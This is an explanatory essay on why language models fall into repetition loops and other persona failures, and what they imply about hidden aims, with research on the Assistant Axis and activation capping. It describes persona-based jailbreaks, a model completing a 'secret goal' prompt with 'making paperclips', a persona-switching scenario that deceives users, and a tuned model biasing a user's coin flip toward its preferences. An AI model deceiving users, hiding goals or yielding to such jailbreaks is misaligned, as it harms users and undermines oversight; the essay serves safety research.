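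Neurologists also learn from the abilities an injury spares. Patients with transient global amnesia can still drive and cook, as the German guideline notes, so these skills can't depend on storing new memories. Some of the model failures support a similar inference. Codex switched to Korean but stayed on the subject, ChatGPT's apology was garbled but kept its manner, and answer thrashing affected one number while leaving the algebra intact. Language, subject, manner and a particular answer can evidently fail separately in a network in ways they seldom do in a healthy person. These partial failures are better evidence of an unfamiliar mechanism than repetition is, because they resemble the human conditions less closely.

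### From a strange mechanism to strange aims

Another commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues offered to bet that if an alien civilisation trained a language model on its own writing, that model would have more in common with today's models than today's models have with people. Someone else suggested the repetition trap of base models as a good example of such a shared trait.

The commenter who made the bet added examples that don't involve failures. Unlike any human programmer, a coding assistant can write a whole file from start to finish without syntax errors or fatigue, yet it begins each session with no memory beyond its notes. The reply was that training data shapes much of what a model does, so a model trained on English can predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, while one trained on Klingon couldn't.

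These two positions are compatible. Training on an alien language would presumably produce induction heads too, as training on artificial text did, if earlier word pairs predicted later ones often enough. The resulting models might loop like ours, though on sentences about other things. So there is a good case that the mechanism is alien, but the model's successes support that conclusion as well as its failures do, and accepting it doesn't settle any question about aims.

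Like Shanahan and colleagues, janus denies that the predictor has any aims. janus compares it to the laws of physics, which govern a rock and agents with different values by the same rules. The Astral Codex Ten post *janus simulators* applies this idea to a chatbot that says it likes its user. According to the post, the model isn't lying about its feelings, just as it wouldn't be if it played Darth Vader and threatened to destroy the user, because both characters are masks and neither reports what GPT-3 feels.

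Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than the writer had. For example, anyone can use a hash function to turn a text into a short code, then write down the code followed by the text. To predict the text from the code, a predictor would have to reverse the function, which is practically impossible. Yudkowsky has also written of the "actual shoggoth" as having a motivation of its own.

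The point about difficulty is sound, but it concerns ability, and showing that a network has goals takes a further argument. Some participants in the debate argue that a network able to simulate a general intelligence would have to be one itself, and that its working rules would then come to function as goals. Opponents answer that physics produces intelligent creatures without being intelligent. The other side replies that physics just computes the next step, however inefficiently, whereas a network with limited resources has to select which aspects of a situation to model in detail. Their main disagreement is about how networks organise their computation, and a repeated sentence isn't evidence for either side.

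In *the void* (2025), a long essay on the history of the Assistant, nostalgebraist gives a different account of what is missing beneath the persona. According to a summary in *Jan's shortform*, the essay starts from the oddity of asking a network to predict a helpful AI assistant when its training text contained none. The instructions and the training constrained the character only lightly, and its traits became more definite as text about AI assistants entered the training data of later models. On this account, what lies behind the early Assistant is mostly an unfinished character description. Richard Ngo replied that people also begin with vague ideas of who they are and fill them in over time.

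In another reply, janus uses Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat, to illustrate how text about a hidden self could arise. If developers punished later models for mentioning Sydney, a story might spread that every model secretly has Sydney's nature and has learned to hide it. Later networks would learn this story from their training text and might act it out.

So even if a model's output stated an inhuman goal during a breakdown, that would be weak evidence that the model had one. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this by starting Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with an unfinished remark about not revealing its secret goal. The network completed the remark with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have created that goal. The network most likely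 gave the Assistant a secret goal typical of fictional AIs.

Some worries about a model's aims don't involve a hidden agent. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that Claude's values won't develop the way human values would, because nobody knows how to make a model learn and grow as people do. That could be true even of a persona that never breaks down.

### Whether aimless loops count against hidden goals

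The failures can also support the opposite conclusion, that perhaps there is no agent beneath the persona. An agent that controlled the output would have little reason to produce 86 copies of one sentence, which gains it nothing and attracts the developers' attention. If such an agent existed, one might expect the text to become more purposeful when the persona failed, but most of it is pointless.

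However, a network's goals might show only where it is competent. Greedy decoding and long runs of one word produce contexts unlike most of the training text, and any planning inside the network could fail there along with everything else. Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, without any human games, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Any goals those networks have can't come from a persona. Such a network would presumably also play senselessly in a position far outside its training, but this wouldn't show that it never tried to win.

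The reply is reasonable, but someone who holds that the network's goals disappear whenever it malfunctions can't also present malfunctions as evidence of those goals.

If failures like these are almost as likely whether or not a chat model's network has goals of its own, they should barely change someone's estimate that it does. Suppose that estimate starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the failures have a 60% chance of occurring if the network has such goals and a 50% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 60/50 = 1.2. This gives odds of 0.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.3/1.3, about 23%. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with the ratio.

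| How the evidence bears on hidden goals | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly against | 0.83 | 17% |
| Slightly in favour | 1.2 | 23% |
| Nine independent failures, each slightly in favour | 5.2 | 56% |
| One finding ten times likelier if goals exist | 10 | 71% |

The 56% shows how a collection of strange transcripts can mislead. Nine weak pieces of evidence add up to strong evidence only if they are independent, and these aren't. Copying circuits probably contribute to several of the cases, so after we count one loop, another with the same cause should change the estimate very little.

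A finding with a ratio near 10 would more likely come from fluent text than from a breakdown. Marks and colleagues describe how this might look on the router view. Suppose developers train a network to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. It might learn to answer as Alice but switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Neither character would be lying, since Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole would deceive the user, and the transcript would look normal.

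### What tuned models do outside the Assistant's turn

A network can stop producing the Assistant without malfunctioning. Claude Opus 4.6 did so when it continued the unformatted request for a cat poem with notebook metadata. Marks and colleagues say this is typical in their experience, and that tuned models show no more sign of coherent goals outside chat transcripts than base models do. They take this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

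The notebook example is better evidence than a loop. The network was working competently and had no Assistant to play, so the reply that goals vanish during malfunctions doesn't apply. The evidence is still limited, because a network with goals would have little reason to pursue them in a notebook's metadata. A setting where the outcome made some difference would be a better test.

Marks and colleagues also report an experiment closer to that. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The model would calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin landed heads, which is among its most preferred tasks, or write a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails, which is among its least preferred. The message stopped just before the user gave the result of the flip, and the network had to continue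 it. The network wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

Because the words were the user's and not the Assistant's, a predictor with no preference between the outcomes should have treated the coin as fair. The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five unwelcome ones and swapping which side of the coin stood for which. The tuned model consistently gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

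This has the feature that the loops lack, because the output leans towards the same kind of outcome when the wording changes. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations:

- On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's.
- The network may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.
- On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the network writes, including other people's lines.

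All three are hard to reconcile with the strict idea that a tuned network is still a pure predictor. But none involves alien aims, meaning goals that belong neither to people nor to the persona, because the preferences match the Assistant's and the base model didn't show them.

A simpler explanation might account for part of the result. The unwelcome task in the published example is harmful, and tuned models resist producing some kinds of harmful text even outside a chat. The network may therefore avoid "tails" because dangerous instructions could follow, even if it has no preference about which task the Assistant gets. A test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model strongly prefers, would help separate these explanations.

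Some evidence from inside models also suggests that post-training adds something new. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found features present only in tuned models, under 1% of the total in one case. Many of these features concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, which suggests that post-training added to the Assistant more than it created a separate agent. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would tend to overlook features that post-training built from scratch.

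The balance could shift as developers do more post-training. Marks and colleagues expect much more of it to create more opportunity for agency outside the personas, although they saw no sign that their model was becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A commenter on their post instead expects reinforcement learning to gradually distort the Assistant itself until it no longer resembles any character in the training text. Any alien aims would then belong to the persona.

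## What persona training and safety testing can learn from these failures

Developers can learn from these failures without settling whether a network has aims of its own. They need to know how firmly post-training has established the Assistant persona and what causes a model to leave it. Lu and colleagues found a way to measure this inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

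### Finding the Assistant Axis

The researchers had each model play 275 characters, from reviewers and tutors to ghosts and hive minds. Each character gave 1,200 answers, one to each of 240 questions under each of five system prompts. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the network's internal activity over the rest to get a vector for each character. They then looked for the direction along which these vectors differed most.

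In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant was only about 3% of the way in from the professional end, but it was much nearer the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average over the role-playing characters. A model's position on the axis is how far its current activity points in that direction.

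Pushing the activity along the axis changes the persona the model adopts. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When pushed slightly away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose when pushed much further.

Lu and colleagues tested what the axis represents before post-training. They took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models more often described supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants, and less often described a spiritual purpose. The association with being an AI seems to form during post-training.

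### What moves a model along the axis, and what holds it in place

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This movement is called persona drift.

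The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was before. The model stayed in the Assistant persona when users requested a checklist or a technical explanation, and moved away from it when they made emotional disclosures or pressed it to reflect on its own workings.

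Models were more likely to answer a harmful question after the previous turn had moved them away from the Assistant (the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52), though drift doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. The risk also depends on which character the model takes on. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit the movement, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a floor on the model's position:

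h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of v. If the position is above 5, h stays the same.

Persona-based jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to these jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. That reduction may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the layers and the floor by their results on the same kinds of test.

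Restoring a model's position doesn't necessarily restore its persona, though. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied how models answer after long coding sessions. When they pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end, its position recovered, but a judge rated its answers slightly less Assistant-like. They pushed at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues found that capping needed several, so the two results don't directly conflict.

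### Measuring the axis during a loop

Lu and colleagues didn't measure the axis during a repetition loop, and apparently nobody else has. The experiment would be fairly cheap, since the axis for Qwen 3 32B is public. It would need at least four kinds of text:

| Text | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| An answer that falls into a loop unprompted | To see whether the position changes before the first repeat, or only afterwards |
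| The same passage, repeated at the user's request | To measure the effect of repetition while the Assistant is doing its job |
| An ordinary answer of the same length | To measure the effect of length |
| A long run of one word | To include a case in which the persona is known to disappear |

If the model drifts away from the Assistant during an unprompted loop, its position on the axis should fall further than it does during requested repetition. If the network is still producing the Assistant, but badly, the two positions should be similar. The researchers could then cap activity along the axis during prompts that often cause loops. If this reduced loops more than capping along random directions did, that would suggest that drift helps cause them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar control on a related axis, comparing each feature's effect with the shift expected from its overlap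 with the axis alone.

The run of one word needs extra care because its tokens can acquire very large vectors, as attention sinks do. A vector that large could give an extreme position regardless of the persona. Dividing each vector by its length would reduce this problem.

The same measurements would be useful for conversations between two copies of a model. The mystical prose at the far end of the axis resembles Claude's spiritual bliss conversations, whereas GPT-5.2's endless system design sounds more like the professional end. If these comparisons hold, a conversation can get stuck even while the model stays in the Assistant persona.

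### Self-conversation as a test of persona training

A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the write-up of the MATS project's self-conversations, suggested running such conversations at intervals during training. The number of turns before the text degenerates would measure the model's robustness. The test takes few resources and needs no human users. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

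But the test doesn't clearly measure how firmly a persona is trained. Another commenter compressed transcripts from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where a higher compression ratio indicates more repetition. The transcripts shrank by a factor of 22 when the model had 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and by a factor of 57 when it had 30,000, even though it had seen far more examples of the Assistant. A developer who used repetition as the measure would have concluded that the training was weakening the persona.

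The choice of prompt can also affect the result. *Mapping LLM attractor states* uses a fixed probe question, and a commenter recommended checking whether the same clusters appear with a very different one. The latest user message also strongly helps keep the model in the Assistant persona, so a test without a user removes support that a deployed model normally has.

A better version of this test might end with an ordinary request and check whether the model returns to the Assistant persona. One of Lu and colleagues' conversations suggests that it can. Qwen was playing an insider-trading broker and giving unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its position returned to the Assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. This kind of recovery is probably closer to what developers mean by a firmly trained persona than how long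 two copies can talk before they run out of things to discuss.

### Changing answers as a sign of wrong rewards

Answer thrashing sometimes pointed to a wrong answer key, so developers could use it to find faulty training problems. Anthropic estimated that it occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview. At that rate, a million transcripts would contain around 100 cases, few enough for people to check by hand.

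Correcting these answer keys might affect more than the model's arithmetic. Marks and colleagues give the example that training a model on incorrect medical answers makes a malicious or sarcastic Assistant more likely. Rewarding an answer that the Assistant has just shown to be wrong could similarly favour a character who knowingly gives false answers, though nobody has tested this for thrashing.

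The absence of thrashing is poor evidence that the remaining answer keys are correct. A network that has fully learned a wrong answer may give it without any sign of conflict, so the worst cases could go unflagged. Thrashing can also occur when the key is correct. Claude Haiku's reversal over 3 + 5 = 8, for example, probably came from a habit of answering "No" and not from a wrong key. Each flagged problem therefore needs an independent solution before anyone changes its key.

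### Loops as a warning of uncertainty

Models often start repeating themselves when they run out of facts, so a loop could be a sign that the answer has gone beyond the model's knowledge. A monitor can detect exact repetition from the output alone. If a list starts repeating at line 14, for example, the monitor could flag that line as the point where the model's knowledge may have ended.

The main weakness of using loops as an alarm is that a model can loop for reasons other than having nothing left to say. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes applying a repetition penalty to a base model and a fine-tuned one. The penalty suppressed loops in both, but it lowered the base model's performance by only 0.4 percentage points, which is within the range of noise, and the fine-tuned model's by 9.7. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned model's repeated passages were part of its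 reasoning, so the alarm would have been misleading for that model even if it worked for the base model.

Loops are also hard to measure. The same paper tried three definitions of looping, but all of them mostly tracked the length of the text, and a finding that the fine-tuned model looped 29 times less turned out to be an effect of length. *Right On Q* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires about eight consecutive repeats or a stuck passage of about 1,000 characters. It deliberately excludes reasoning that reaches the same conclusion again in new words, so a monitor built on it would miss that kind of repetition.

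Removing loops can make the underlying error harder to notice, because readers spot a repeated name more easily than a plausible invented one. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that a loop often depends on a few tokens near its start, so a small correction there can prevent it. But the correction doesn't give the model any new facts. Suppose a model listing names has run out of correct ones, and its next line has a 70% chance of being a repeat, a 20% chance of being an invented name and a 10% chance of being a statement that the list is finished. Blocking repeats and rescaling the rest raises the chance of an invented name to 67% and the chance of stopping to 33%.

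Developers should therefore count the correct, invented and unfinished answers both before and after removing loops. They could also switch off the repetition penalty during testing and keep it on for users, so that only testers see the loops and can treat them as a warning. The more lasting remedy is to train the model to stop or admit that it doesn't know.

### Two inferences to avoid

The point where a conversation ends up need not be a goal of the model. One reply to the MATS write-up compares this to a person who eats every crisp in the bowl because each one is easy to take, even though on reflection they are full and would rather stop.

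A subject can be a common ending for conversations simply because the model rarely leaves it. Suppose a conversation has a 2% chance of turning to farewells at each message, and a 0.1% chance of leaving them once there. After 30 messages, 45% of conversations will be on farewells, and after 100, 84% will be. If the chance of leaving were 10%, the share would never exceed 17%, even though the model turned to farewells just as readily. So a test of whether the model prefers an ending should offer it a choice of endings at the start, vary the wording, and see whether it will give something up to get one of them.

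Developers can also make the opposite mistake of inferring too much from good behaviour. The three models Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions directly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time after a persona-based jailbreak. Thousands of harmless answers to direct questions would not have revealed this vulnerability, just as ordinary prompts had revealed almost none of the text that ChatGPT produced after repeating one word.

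*ContextEcho* tests a less hostile case, real coding sessions with up to thousands of steps. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the original session was undisturbed. They compared the answer with the model's answer after meaningless filler of the same length. In a fresh chat, for example, a model might deny having a favourite programming language, but after the session it chose Python.

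On a scale from 0 to 3 for Assistant-like manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session. Most of this drift is harmless, and its measured size depends on the judge. Across 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed about whether the average score had fallen. A check without a judge found a practical effect. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13.8 times as much at one late point in the session as it did after filler. It still followed instructions that fixed the exact output.

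The drift often appeared early and didn't steadily grow. Sonnet 4.6 showed it within 25 steps, and Sonnet 4.5 showed it at the first step. So a test needs a realistic context, but not always a huge one. Results from one model also don't carry over to another, since a later round of tests found a drop of 1.20 in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

Highly repetitive contexts and text without chat markers need their own tests. Models can behave worse than expected there, but also better, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided dangerous instructions without any chat format.

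### Whether understanding the persona is enough

Marks and colleagues point out that if all of an AI assistant's goals belong to the Assistant character, developers only need to give that character safe intentions to make the AI safe. Auditors could look for familiar traits such as resentment or paranoia, and use human writing to find how the network represents them. Developers could also add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the early training data led to better-behaved assistants.

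Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the base model already has. For instance, a base model can write good code but often writes bad code because bad code is common. The evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in their original training text, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

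The other reason is that reusing a persona is an easy way to meet the goals of post-training. The network has already learned to model many kinds of people with many kinds of goals, and nearly all post-training consists of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly give the desired answer. Training probably tends to adapt what the network has already learned, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

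Both reasons could weaken as reinforcement learning grows. More training leaves more room for agency outside the persona. It may also involve tasks unlike any human work, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once, for which a human-like character might be a poor starting point. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether networks treat a chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking or only as a calculation that helps produce the answer. If they treat it only as a calculation, the persona gives no reason to expect the reasoning to stay readable.

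However, each generation of assistants adds to the text the next one learns from, so the idea of an AI assistant may become more detailed over time and easier for later training to reuse.

Even a complete account of the Assistant's intentions wouldn't predict every failure, because an Assistant that means well can still get stuck in a repetition loop. So developers need to test the network's reliability separately from the persona's values.

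Researchers could also look for agency outside the persona by repeating the coin-flip test, in which Sonnet 4.5 favoured the Assistant's preferred outcome, on copies of the model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. If later copies began to favour outcomes that the Assistant did not prefer when asked directly, the persona would no longer be a sufficient guide to the model's behaviour.
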